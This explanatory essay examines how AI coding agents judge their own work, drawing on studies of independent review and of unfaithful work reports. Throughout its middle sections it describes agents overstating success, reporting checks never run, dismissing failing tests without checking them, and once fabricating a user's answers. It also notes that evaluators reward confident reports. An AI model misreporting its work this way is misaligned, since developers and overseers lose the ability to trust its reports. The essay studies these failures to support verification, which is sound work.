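# Separating generation from evaluation in AI-assisted software work

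## How coding agents judge their own work, and what a separate evaluator is

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reads their output in a loop until it declares a task finished. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works on it, sometimes over hundreds of steps, then reports what it did. The code it produces is the artifact, which can be a single function, a patch (a set of changes to existing code) or a whole application. The model or agent that writes the artifact is the generator. Whatever judges the artifact is the evaluator, which can be a person, a suite of automated tests or a model. A reviewer is an evaluator that judges the code by reading it, without running it.

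Very often the same model writes the code and judges it. The developer asks the agent whether the code works, and the agent answers in the conversation where it wrote the code. That answer can matter a lot. Anthropic's guide to good practice describes a check the agent can run itself as the difference between a session "you watch and one you walk away from", and a developer who has walked away has little to rely on except the agent's verdict.

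### From request to merge

In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a coding agent is given the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The harness, the program that gives the model its tools and passes results back to it, sends the model this request along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model asks to run `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The harness runs the command and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then reads auth.ts and its test file, auth.test.ts, edits auth.ts, and runs the tests again. This time all three pass. The loop ends when the model replies without asking for a tool, saying in one sentence that it has fixed the bug and that the tests now pass.

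The stopping rule depends only on the form of the model's output. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same rule in OpenAI's agent, where the model either asks for a tool or writes a message to the user, and the message ends the turn. The rule doesn't depend on test results, so the loop would also have ended if the model had written its closing sentence straight after the first test run, with three failures in the log. Anthropic's harness marks a run that ends normally as a "success" to distinguish it from a run that hit a limit on turns or spending, but a developer could easily take the word to mean that the work is correct.

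People mostly decide what happens next. The developer reads the message, perhaps reads the changes too, and merges them into the shared version of the program. On many teams, the change first goes up as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can comment on. Anthropic sells an AI reviewer for pull requests, but approval is still "a human call", according to the company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*.

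By the time a person looks, the generator has already judged its own work at four points. The earliest is the choice of tests. In the login example somebody had written the tests beforehand, and the model only had to run them. A new feature may have none, so the agent writes a few or tries the code on some inputs. A check that the generator chooses or writes, and then runs on its own code, is a self-test, and it covers only the cases that occurred to the generator. Ready-made tests leave some room as well: an agent with permission to edit files could have got its three passes by changing auth.test.ts. (A hidden test, which checks the required behaviour and which the generator cannot see, takes this choice away.)

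The generator also interprets the output, and a screenshot or a page of log messages requires much more interpretation than a count of passed tests. Glenford Myers's textbook *The Art of Software Testing* tells testers to write down the expected result before they run anything, because otherwise they tend to mistake a plausible wrong result for a right one. The book also mentions experiments in which people missed errors whose symptoms were plainly visible in the printed output.

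The generator also decides when to stop. In an ordinary session, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent stops when it "judges it has completed the task" or needs more information. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude stops when the work looks done, and without a check to run, it has no other signal. Developers can take this decision away from the generator. In Claude Code, they can state a goal, and a separate evaluator model checks whether it has been met each time the agent tries to finish. They can also install a script that blocks the agent from ending its turn until a check passes, although the harness overrides the script after eight blocks in a row.

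The agent's closing message is its work report, an account of what it did, checked and achieved. The harness also keeps a tool record, a log of the commands the agent ran and their output. The two agree in the login example, but the model writes its report the way it writes any other text, and no step of the basic loop compares the report with the record. Sometimes the reader of the report cannot easily compare them either. According to Anthropic's documentation, an agent that hands part of a job to a subagent (a second agent that it starts for the purpose) gets back only the subagent's final response. Anthropic advises having agents show the command and its output instead of asserting that things went well.

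### What the model reads when it reviews its own code

A model's context is all the text available to it when it answers. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code's context includes the conversation so far, file contents, command output, the project's instruction files, saved notes and the harness's own instructions. The model works only from this text and what it learned in training. It reads in the transcript that it wrote the code an hour ago, rather than remembering it as a programmer would.

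According to Bolin, each time the developer sends a message in Codex, the harness resends the entire history to the model with the new message at the end, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. The history contains the earlier messages, the tool calls and their results. It also contains the model's reasoning between steps, part of which is encrypted in a form that OpenAI's servers can decode.

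If the developer types "review the code you just wrote", the model does a same-session review. By the time it gets this request, its context already contains the code, the plan, its reasons for each choice, a test run that passed, and its own statement that the bug is fixed. In a very long session, the harness shortens the history by replacing the older part with a summary. According to Anthropic's documentation, the summary keeps recent exchanges and key decisions but may drop specific instructions from early in the session. A model reviewing its code late in the session could therefore see its earlier decisions but not some of the instructions they were supposed to follow.

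Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, a single-author study of AI reviewers, argues that the session history anchors the reviewer, so its later judgement stays close to what it read first. A reviewer that has just read the explanation for an odd line of code is inclined to accept the line. Song also argues that models handle long inputs less reliably than short ones, and the session that produces an artifact routinely runs to 50,000 tokens (fragments of words) or more, against about 5,000 for the artifact and a review prompt. Both points seem plausible, but the history also contains information a reviewer could use, such as the original request and the constraints the developer mentioned. Experiments are needed to show whether the history does more harm than good, and Song's own experiment supports the argument less strongly than the paper's first version reported.

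The obvious remedy is a fresh session, a new conversation without the exchange that produced the artifact. Anthropic recommends this for review because the reviewer then sees the changes and the criteria but not the reasoning behind the changes. This is a vendor's advice, not a measured result. A new session can also still have access to earlier context. In Claude Code, Anthropic explains, it loads the project's instruction files and the beginning of a file of notes that the agent saved for itself. It can also look up recent changes to the project. A subagent normally starts with an empty conversation, but a "forked" one starts with a copy of the entire existing conversation. Resuming an old session restores all of its context.

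### What a generator and an evaluator can share

The conversation is only one of the things that can tie a verdict to the work it is about. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a paper from October 2026, sets out four kinds of independence and treats each as a yes-or-no property of a review:

- Context independence: the reviewer has no access to the conversation that produced the artifact. In Song's notation its findings follow P(findings | artifact) and not P(findings | artifact, G), where G is the transcript of that conversation.
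- Temporal independence: the reviewer makes a single pass, with no memory of earlier rounds of review on the same artifact.
- Structural independence: the reviewer does not work as the generator's subordinate, a position that invites deference.
- Model independence: the reviewer is a different model, typically from a different developer.

The word "temporal" is a little misleading, because the distinction depends on whether the second round's context includes the first round's findings, not on how much time has passed. As Song points out in the earlier paper, a new session starts with no information from an old one, whether a second or a year has gone by.

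Structural independence is easy to lose by accident. The review subagent that Anthropic recommends has a fresh context, but the session that wrote the code starts the subagent, receives its findings and decides which to act on. If that session also writes the subagent's instructions, it sets the criteria for judging its own code.

Model independence addresses errors that persist across sessions of the same model. If a model has wrongly learned that a library function returns sorted results, a fresh reviewer running on that model will make the same mistake and pass code that relies on it. A different model may catch the error, but Song cautions that using one does not guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors.

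A reviewer can be independent of the generator in all four of Song's senses and still share its misreading of the requirements. Suppose a shop asks for free shipping on orders over $50. The generator takes this to include an order of exactly $50, writes "orders of $50 or more" into its plan, and codes and tests accordingly. A different model in a fresh session, given the code and the plan, finds that they match and approves the bug. Showing the reviewer the shop's own words would probably fix this case. Showing it only the code, which Song calls information restriction and treats as a modifier on the four dimensions, would keep the generator's plan out of its context. But the reviewer would then have no way of knowing what the shop wanted. And if the shop wrote "over $50" but meant "$50 or more", every evaluator that works from the request will check the code against the wrong rule.

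### The human precedent

Human testers knew about this problem long before AI. The second principle in *The Art of Software Testing* is that "a programmer should avoid attempting to test his or her own program." Some of the reasons are psychological. Like writers proofreading their own work, programmers know what they meant to write and do not really want to find mistakes in it. They also struggle to switch from building something to trying to break it. Whatever their motives, programmers who have misunderstood the specification will probably carry the same misunderstanding into the tests. This reason, which the shipping example also illustrates, seems to apply to AI more directly than pride or fear of a supervisor. Programmers can still find some of their own errors, and according to Myers's book, the original programmer is the more efficient person to correct an error once somebody has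 found it. The University of Auckland's lecture slides on the book, *Myers' testing principles* (2015), ask how likely an independent outsider is to know what the customer wants, and whether some tests should be secret from the programmer.

Makers of safety-critical software formalised the separation of building from checking as independent verification and validation. NASA's *IV&V Overview* describes verification as checking whether developers are building the product right, and validation as checking whether they are building the right product. NASA's *SWE-141* requires the practice on the agency's most important projects, including human spaceflight. In the early 1990s, a committee that examined the Space Shuttle's software divided independence into three parts in the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*. Managerial independence means that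 the checkers answer to a different organisation and choose what to examine, and financial independence means that the developers' side does not control their budget. Technical independence, the closest to the AI case, requires checkers who took no part in the development and who form their own understanding of the problem without influence from the developers. It also requires separate tools, because a tool that both teams use can mask an error from both of them, much as a single model can when it serves as generator and reviewer. The committee warned that checkers embedded in the development team may unconsciously approve faulty group decisions, but the Air Force told it that the further a checking team was from the daily work, the longer its findings took to reach the developers.

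### Precision, recall and F1

Most experiments on AI review use the same three numbers to compare reviewers. If a piece of code has 4 defects and a reviewer makes 5 findings, 2 of them real, the reviewer has 2 true positives (real defects found), 3 false positives (false alarms) and 2 false negatives (defects missed).

Precision is the share of the findings that are real:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} = \frac{2}{5} = 40\%$$

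Recall is the share of the defects that the reviewer found:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} = \frac{2}{4} = 50\%$$

F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \cdot 0.4 \cdot 0.5}{0.4 + 0.5} \approx 44.4\%$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a reviewer cannot get a good score by flagging everything. A reviewer who makes 40 findings on the same code and catches all 4 defects has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. The ordinary average would be 55%, but F1 is about 18%. A reviewer who makes a single correct finding has a precision of 100%, a recall of 25% and an F1 of 40%, only a little below the reviewer in the first example. A team that loses an hour to every false alarm might prefer the single correct finding, but a team that writes pacemaker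 software would not. F1 weighs precision and recall equally, regardless of how much harm a false alarm or a missed defect does.

False alarms are a particular worry with AI reviewers. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and that a developer who tries to fix them all ends up with unnecessary code. On code with no defects, any finding makes precision zero, and recall is undefined because there is nothing to find.

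The formulas also require knowing where all the defects are. Researchers often plant errors themselves for this purpose, as Song did. If a reviewer then finds a real defect that nobody planted, it counts as a false positive, so the measured precision can be too low.

Song computes F1 for each review and then takes the mean, which generally gives a different number from applying the formula to average precision and average recall. If one review has 100% precision and 20% recall, and another has 20% precision and 100% recall, both averages are 60%, so the formula gives an F1 of 60%. Each review's own F1 is only 33%, so the mean of the two scores is also 33%.

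## When the agent's report contradicts its own logs

A developer returning to a finished session usually reads the agent's work report first, and may read nothing else. The session's tool record still exists, though, so anyone patient enough can compare the two.

Researchers at Peking University and Microsoft published a detailed comparison of this kind in November 2026, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls a report unfaithful if it makes a false or unsupported claim about the agent's own actions or results, even without any intent to deceive. Of 435 reports sampled from real sessions, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim.

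The sessions came from *SWE-chat*, a growing public dataset of about 6,000 sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents for their own work. It holds more than 63,000 user prompts and 355,000 tool calls. The developers had opted into a tool that logs their sessions, so the dataset over-represents early adopters and excludes companies' private code.

Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. They excluded reports that were out of scope or hard to classify, which left 435. One author labelled the claims in these reports against the preceding conversation and tool record, and another verified the labels. They labelled a claim faithful only if the record supported everything it covered, including the conditions and the version of the code it referred to. They labelled it unfaithful only if they found evidence against it or a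 specific point at which it went beyond the record. A missing test was not enough on its own. For example, an agent that says it added a button has not misreported anything just because it never tried the button.

When the evidence was missing, the two authors left the claim unresolved but still counted the report in the total, so the real share may be somewhat higher than 37%. However, an author who verifies a colleague's labels already knows what the colleague thought, so having two people label independently would have been a stronger check.

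### "Done" and "deployed and healthy"

In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent had to update an open pull request. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, then pushed the result and reported "Done." But the pull request had not changed. It followed a branch (a named line of changes) in the contributor's fork, a personal copy of the repository, and the agent had created a new branch in the main repository instead.

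The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried again with the branch name it thought the pull request used, but nothing changed. It eventually found that it had been pushing to the wrong repository. It connected to the fork, pushed the merged code there, and checked that the pull request now pointed to that code and had no conflicts.

Nothing in the original log was false, and 225 passing tests are good evidence about the code. But the tests ran on the agent's working copy, so they would have passed wherever the agent sent the code afterwards. Checking the pull request would have revealed the mistake immediately, but the agent checked it only after the user complained.

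In another session, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production, the live version of the service, was "deployed and healthy". The log showed a healthy result from a deployment, but it was for an older commit (a saved version of the code). Later checks found the old process still running and the new build not yet started. A health check tests whether the running program responds properly, so a program without the fix can pass it.

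### What the agents admitted

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding-agent sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. They found 16,118 such episodes. In 22.58% of them, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early.

Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 annotations in this group and kept the 395 claims where the agent admitted or corrected an error after a user's challenge. The records were good enough to establish what had gone wrong in 339 of these, which two authors independently sorted into eleven subtypes. They agreed fairly well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.757, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

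| Category | What the agent got wrong | Claims | Share of 339 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success (235 claims, 69.3%) | Called incomplete work complete | 110 | 32.4% |
| | Promised behaviour that fails under some condition | 71 | 20.9% |
| | Took a partial result as proof that the whole thing works | 56 | 16.5% |
| Misreported observations (45 claims, 13.3%) | The outcome of a check | 21 | 6.2% |
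| | What it did, or when | 13 | 3.8% |
| | A number | 11 | 3.2% |
| Faulty technical explanations (42 claims, 12.4%) | Presented a guess about a cause as established | 25 | 7.4% |
| | Stated an incorrect rule about how software behaves | 17 | 5.0% |
| Misattributed evidence (28 claims, 8.3%) | Credited work or results to the wrong object | 13 | 3.8% |
| | Credited them to the wrong version | 12 | 3.5% |
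| | Named the wrong source | 3 | 0.9% |

Some claims have more than one label, so the categories add up to more than 339.

Agents that overstated their success had often done real work. One agent raised the default limit on a search from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page's search requests still set the limit to 100, which overrode the new default. Another agent replaced a text field with a dropdown in one form, got a passing build, and reported "All changes are in place", but two other controls on the same page still used text fields.

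Only 6.2% of the claims misreported the outcome of a check, and not all of these directly contradicted a log. It seems fairly unusual for an agent to read "3 failed" and write "all passed." In a less clear-cut case, one agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and style problems, but filtered the output down to one summary line: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." The line shows that Biome ran and changed nothing, but not that it found no problems, and a later run did find a formatting error.

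These shares can't be assumed to hold for the 37% of sampled reports, because they describe claims that a user noticed and an agent then admitted. The paper gives no such breakdown for the random sample. Users are much less likely to notice that a report misquotes a log they never opened than that a page still doesn't work, so the admitted cases may well understate how often reports misquote logs.

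Resolving a problem of this kind took a median of three further user turns and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. A few cases took much longer, which raised the averages to 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages during these exchanges, compared with 18% in a sample from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably with the broken software rather than the report.

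Misreporting may be becoming a larger part of what goes wrong. Tang and colleagues found that its share of episodes grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of episodes fell. But the growth was not statistically significant within either group of agents, those in code editors or those on the command line. Command-line sessions, where misreporting is more common, became more numerous over the period, so the changing mix could explain part of the trend.

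### Four gaps between a claim and the log

An unfaithful claim can relate to the log in several ways, and a checker needs a different method for each.

Sometimes the log directly contradicts the agent's claim. One agent in the study by Yang and colleagues added four files to a list of pending tasks and reported that the list had grown from 6 to 14, but the directory listing in its own log showed 10. A reader, or even a simple program, can find this kind of mistake by checking the number against the log.

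An agent may also report a check it never ran. A separate study of 8,600 coding sessions, published in August 2026, describes an agent that listed a new navigation link among the things it had verified, although the link was on a page behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The link was quite possibly there, since the agent had added it to the code and the deployment had succeeded. Nothing in the log contradicts the agent's claim, so a checker has to notice that the verification step is missing.

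A real check can also prove something other than what the agent reports, as the 225 tests did. In another case, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the program it was meant to extend. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that it should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it in the real program. To catch this, a checker has to work out what the test covered, because one that only searches the log for a passing test will find it and approve the claim.

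Finally, a result can be stale, meaning it was true of an earlier version. The healthy deployment was one example. In another, an agent told a user that a fix was "already on that PR", but the project had merged that pull request more than an hour before the fix existed. Comparing commit identifiers and timestamps usually settles such cases.

Requiring agents to run the tests before they finish would help in cases where the agent skipped its checks. It would not have helped with the pull request or the deployment, where the agent had run a check and could point to the result. Anthropic's advice to have agents show the command and its output goes further, but the developer would still have to notice that the output refers to an older commit.

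### Why one study counts 37% and another 1.8%

The August study found severe overselling in 1.8% of its SWE-chat sessions. The rest of its 8,600 sessions came from the researchers' own use of coding agents. Yang and colleagues' 37% comes from the same SWE-chat dataset, and the basic definitions are similar. In the August study, an agent oversells when a reasonable user would think the work is more complete or better verified than the evidence in the session supports. The 1.8% is probably lower mostly because it counts only severe cases.

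To count as severe, overselling had to be flagrant or have serious consequences. Serious consequences included untested code going live, a misdescribed operation that nobody could undo, and a concealed security flaw. Flagrant cases included persistent false claims, claims the agent appeared to know were false, and fabrication. In one session, a tool for asking the user questions broke and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up the answers, saved them to a file as the user's decisions, and summarized them for the user. The researchers classed this as severe even though the file was easy to withdraw. They classed the navigation link as overselling, but not as severe.

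The flagrant group also excludes honest mistakes. A case is not flagrant if the agent drew its conclusion from a real signal and seems to believe it, however wrong the conclusion is. Both "Done" and "deployed and healthy" look like mistakes of this sort. They count towards the 37% but probably not the 1.8%.

The two teams also treated small errors and doubtful cases differently. Yang and colleagues counted a report as unfaithful if a single claim in it failed, even a wrong explanation of why an audio player was silent, and a long report gives an agent many chances to get something wrong. The August study ignored claims that would not change what a user did next. The researchers used one language model, Claude Opus 5, as the judge and another, GPT-5.6 Sol, to argue against every severe verdict. They also adjusted their instructions several times to reduce false alarms. If the evidence for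 severity was unclear, the judge had to decide in the agent's favour.

Yang and colleagues looked at one report per session, whereas the August study judged each session at its worst point, and a session can contain several reports. Unlike the other differences, this one by itself would have made the August figure the higher of the two.

The 37% is the relevant figure for a developer who wants to know whether every statement in a report is safe to build on. The 1.8% is closer to the rate at which an agent badly misleads its user, so I would not average the two numbers or treat one as a correction of the other. Even 1.8% is a lot for a busy team. At 1,000 sessions a month, it would mean about 18 severe cases, if the team's sessions resemble the public ones.

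### Reports that match the log

Agents look better in controlled experiments, where researchers choose the tasks and count every run. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents tasks in small repositories, mainly to find out how a page of written rules affects their behaviour. For two of them, Claude Code and Codex CLI, Dhuri could read the test commands in the logs. In all 288 of their steps, each covering one request from the prompt to the final message, the agent ran the tests before that message. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of hidden failures, found that agents ran tests in 99.7% of the requests it sampled.

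Dhuri counted 209 claims of completion across all four agents. In 11 of these cases, fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. All 11 came from Codex CLI working under the page of rules. It had read one rule strictly and added a requirement that was not in the tasks, and the mistake carried over within four repositories because later steps built on earlier ones. The agent's own tests had passed, as it reported, so its reports matched the log even though they were wrong about the task, at least as Dhuri understood it.

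Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, tempted agents more directly, using small repositories that each offered a right way to do the job and a shortcut that only looked finished. Parikh tested 14 configurations, each a coding product or a model in a common harness. In 12 runs each, most never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. Parikh also compared the final messages with the command logs over 18 runs per configuration to find runs in which the agent claimed passing tests without running any, failed to mention a destructive command, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in 5 runs and Claude Code in 2, but most configurations never did.

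These tasks were easy, and the main files of Dhuri's applications had only 57 to 123 lines. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) set much harder tasks, such as building an agent that translates scientific PDFs and displays the translation beside the original. Most of the results were poor, and the best builder averaged 19.1 points out of 100 on the agents it built from scratch. Yet the builder's own records contradicted claims of completion in only 6 of the 42 final reports on these builds. The same was true of 3 of the 19 reports on a second set of tasks, in which the builder had to improve an existing agent.

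All nine of the contradicted reports claimed completion, and none of the reports that admitted partial failure were contradicted. The sample is small, but it suggests that developers can usually trust an admission of failure and check only the reports that claim completion.

When researchers count only the cases where an agent claimed to have finished but its own logs showed otherwise, they find rates from zero to about 15%, apart from Gemini CLI's 5 in 18, which also includes reports that left things out. The 37% comes from a broader question and messier tasks. A benchmark task typically ends when the code in one directory works, with no contributor's fork to push to and no production server that may still be running last week's version. I suspect that much of the trouble in real sessions comes from those extra steps, although none of these studies tests this directly.

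### Evaluators that reward the report

An evaluator that reads only the agent's closing message cannot distinguish an agent that finished the task from one that falsely claims it did, so it will give both the same mark. It will give a lower mark to an agent that admits failure. If a company trains its model on those marks, it teaches the model to write confident reports, whether or not the work improves.

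Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that even evaluators with much more to read can make this mistake. The main data come from 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, in which agents built on eight recent models handled flight changes, refunds and phone problems. A program checked the final state of the database, which showed whether a refund had gone through. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations, and in 616 of these they told the customer that the job was done. That is 36% of the failures, but only about 6% of all conversations.

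In a second dataset, where agents write code to operate email, payment and shopping apps, the figure is far higher, at 75.8%. This is also a share of failed runs, not of all runs. It covers only agent designs that sometimes admitted failure, and they used old models such as GPT-4o.

Advani then asked five language models to judge a sample of the customer-service conversations. The judges could read each conversation in full, including the results of the agent's tool calls. Advani scored them by AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The best judge scored 0.64, and it did no better when it also had the full task specification.

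The judges did even worse when comparing false successes with honest failures. The agent had failed in both cases, but the judges usually rated the agent that admitted it as less successful. Their scores were between 0.18 and 0.30, far below chance. In a small follow-up test, Advani rewrote the closing messages of honest failures in a confident style, and this alone changed the verdict in roughly 20–25% of cases.

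The judges in this experiment, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may check the tool results more carefully. A much simpler program did better than these judges, using only the words and word pairs in each conversation, after training on examples that Advani had labelled. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, against 13% for the best judge. Half of its flags were false alarms, and it lost much of its accuracy when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. A program like this can help a person decide which conversations to check first, but it can't verify whether a refund went through.

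In the customer-service data, false successes made up 45% of the failures in airline conversations and 48% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. There, the simulated customer could independently check the results, such as whether the phone now worked. Agents may be less inclined to claim success when the customer can check, but Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only area with this arrangement and may differ from the others in other ways.

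Yang and colleagues point to a case in which training seems to have produced the effect. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that imitates the responses of software tools, learned to add assurances of success to its imitations. A judge model then gave them higher scores, although they had not become more accurate.

### Comparing the report with the record

The alternative is to have a separate checker verify each claim. Yang and colleagues built one, called FaithDetector, on the model GPT-6 Astra. It receives the complete report and the part of the session before it, but nothing from afterwards, so a user's later complaint cannot reveal the answer. FaithDetector picks out the claims that the record can confirm or refute, compares each with the record, and returns a verdict with the passage in question, the evidence and a reason. It uses the categories from the admitted cases as a guide to what to look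 for, such as a result that belongs to a different version of the code.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" With this prompt, the model found 60% of the unfaithful claims, while FaithDetector found 87%. FaithDetector also raised fewer false alarms, with a precision of 91% against 79%.

The evaluation covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. The published percentages imply that 484 were unfaithful, or about one in five. FaithDetector caught 421 of them and raised 42 false alarms, while the plain prompt caught 289 and raised 78. Of the 162 reports with an unfaithful claim, 105 had only one or two, so the other 57 must contain more than two thirds of the unfaithful claims.

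A stricter comparison can catch more false claims, but it can also flag claims that people accept. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector caught the difference and the plain prompt did not. In another, an agent reported that the command `npm install` had created a certain file. The command normally does create that file, and the log showed that it had run successfully, so the human annotators accepted the claim. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never checked that the file existed.

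The 87% figure may be somewhat too high, because the same team defined the categories, labelled the reports and built the detector. The team acknowledges that its labels may share errors with the detector. The comparison also leaves unclear how much of the improvement comes from the categories, because FaithDetector differs from the plain prompt in other ways, such as its instruction to go through the report claim by claim.

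FaithDetector is separate from the generator, but it lacks what Song calls context independence because it has to read the session in which the agent did the work to find the evidence. A reviewer in a fresh session with only the code could not have known how many tests had passed or where the agent had pushed its changes. However, the agent's explanations could anchor the checker, as Song warns. One could remove everything the agent wrote and leave only the user's requests and the tool results. Advani tried this with the customer-service judges, but the strongest judge improved only from 0.576 to 0.605.

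The record can also lack the evidence needed to check a claim. A log that ends before the new build starts cannot show whether that build works. For this reason, *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) has its verifier run the product through the same command or web page as a user, and rely only on the output it observes. If the verifier can't run the decisive check, it must report the item as "unverified" and not assume that it works. In the pull request case, a verifier with these instructions would have had to open the pull request.

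Yang and colleagues warn that training a model with a checker of this kind could teach it to write misleading reports that the checker misses. The model could also learn to say very little, since an agent that claims nothing makes no false claims. They suggest testing a scoring method on three reports about the same piece of work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate, and one that hedges everything. All three should get the same mark for the work, and the accurate one should get the best mark for reporting.

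Even a perfect comparison of the agent's reports with its logs would not have flagged the 11 Codex reports in Dhuri's experiment. The agent wrote that all its tests had passed, and the logs showed that they had. The mistake was in what the agent had chosen to test, and only tests that the agent had not written revealed it.

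## When the agent's own tests pass and hidden tests fail

The 11 Codex reports in Dhuri's experiment followed false greens, cases where the agent's own tests pass but the hidden tests fail. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often false greens occur when nobody checks the work along the way. The researchers, most of them at Tencent, gave ten coding agents 73 features to build in open-source projects written in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. The agents build each feature in 2 to 10 stages, 263 in all, based on how the project's developers extended it. In one task, the agent first adds a command, `app.run()`, that starts a job and returns an identifier. It then adds `app.runAndWait()`, which also waits for the job to finish, and in the third stage makes the feature accept files.

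For each stage, the agent receives a description of the required behaviour, with acceptance criteria, and a contract that lists the exact names, parameters and error messages. It keeps the same session and copy of the code throughout, and it can write and run any tests it likes. When it finishes a stage, the researchers run two sets of hidden tests, one for the new behaviour and one for existing behaviour. The agent never learns the result. If its code fails, it still gets the next description and builds on the faulty code.

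The agents passed both sets of tests in 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of finished features passed a final hidden check of the whole feature. Even the strongest agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 83.6% to 49.3%.

### What a passing self-test is worth

The agents ended 73.8% of stages with a passing self-test. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

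The difference is easier to judge as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\frac{0.527 / 0.473}{0.504 / 0.496} = \frac{1.114}{1.016} \approx 1.10$$

The agent's own tests passed at the end of about 77% of the stages that passed the hidden tests and about 70% of the stages that failed them. Seeing the agent's tests pass therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 1.1. A developer who initially thought a stage equally likely to be right or wrong would then put the odds at 11 to 10.

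| Stages | Passed the hidden tests | Passed them after a green self-test | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stages | 50.4% | 52.7% | 1.10 |
| Stages that follow a passed stage | 70.2% | 71.3% | 1.05 |
| Stages that follow a failed stage | 22.6% | 24.5% | 1.11 |
| All stages, Claude Opus 5.5 only | 68.4% | 68.6% | 1.01 |

After a failed stage, only 24.5% of green results were right. Wang and colleagues describe the self-test as least reliable at this point, which is true of the share of green results that are right. But the self-test adds as little information as before, since the multiplier has hardly changed. The share fell mainly because the stage was less likely to be right in the first place. Harder tasks explain only a little of that lower chance. When the researchers compared agents on the same stage of the same task, 72.6% passed if their previous stage had passed and 29.0%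 if it had failed.

In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never detected the earlier error. In the 50 stages where it did, it repaired the error 34 times. Stages that followed a failure ended on a passing self-test about as often as other stages did (713 of roughly 980).

These figures depend on labels that three language models assigned to the session logs. The first author labelled a sample without seeing the models' labels, and the two sets agreed on the result of the last test in 163 of 179 cases. One of the three models, Tencent's Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also among the ten under test, although a majority vote decided each label.

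In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, researchers at Amazon got a similar result from a different setup. They gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 successive requests, all in Python projects, and started a new conversation for every request. These requests were easier for the agents, and only 8.6% of 55,487 submissions failed the hidden tests for their own request. Of the submissions that followed a passing test run, 8.3% failed, so their odds of success were about 1.04 times the odds for all submissions.

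The same researchers also looked at what agents wrote at the end of 300 failed and 300 successful submissions, drawn from an earlier set of runs by five agents. The agent's last test run had passed and the agent had claimed success before 184 of the failures and 149 of the successes, so this combination was more common when the work was wrong. Because the researchers chose equal numbers of failures and successes, 184 out of 333 is not the rate at which confident submissions fail. Nearly half of the gap comes from one model, Claude Fable 5. Harder requests may also contribute, by leading agents both to test more and to make more mistakes. The agents had written their own tests before 22% of the failures and 10% of the successes.

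### Failing tests that the agents explained away

A failing self-test should be a clearer signal, because it gives the agent a concrete problem. In FeatureArc, 367 stages ended on a failing self-test. In 321 of them, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it.

An agent that says its changes did not cause a test failure is sometimes right. Real projects do contain broken tests, and 45.2% of the stages that ended with failing tests passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. An agent can check its explanation by running the same test on the code from before the stage began. If the test fails there too, the new changes did not cause the failure. The agents ran this check in only 23 of the 321 cases. Hunyuan 4 Preview, for example, gave this explanation in 44 of the 46 stages it ended with failing tests and checked it in 5.

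Even this check is incomplete in a long session, because the starting code already includes the agent's earlier work. A test that fails on that code was failing before the current stage, but the agent may have caused the failure in an earlier stage.

The BOBA researchers sampled 300 failed submissions. In at least 43 of them, or about one in seven, the agent's own output had named a test that later failed in the hidden check, and that test was still failing when the agent last mentioned it. The agent had the right evidence in these cases and submitted anyway. Better reading of failing test results would help, but most of the 300 failures would remain.

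### How a test repeats the misreading

A generator that misreads the shop's free-shipping rule, "over $50", as "$50 or more" can still test the boundary carefully. Its test places an order of exactly $50, checks that shipping is free, and passes. The test covers the right requirement at the right point, but its expected value is wrong, and more tests based on the same misreading will also pass.

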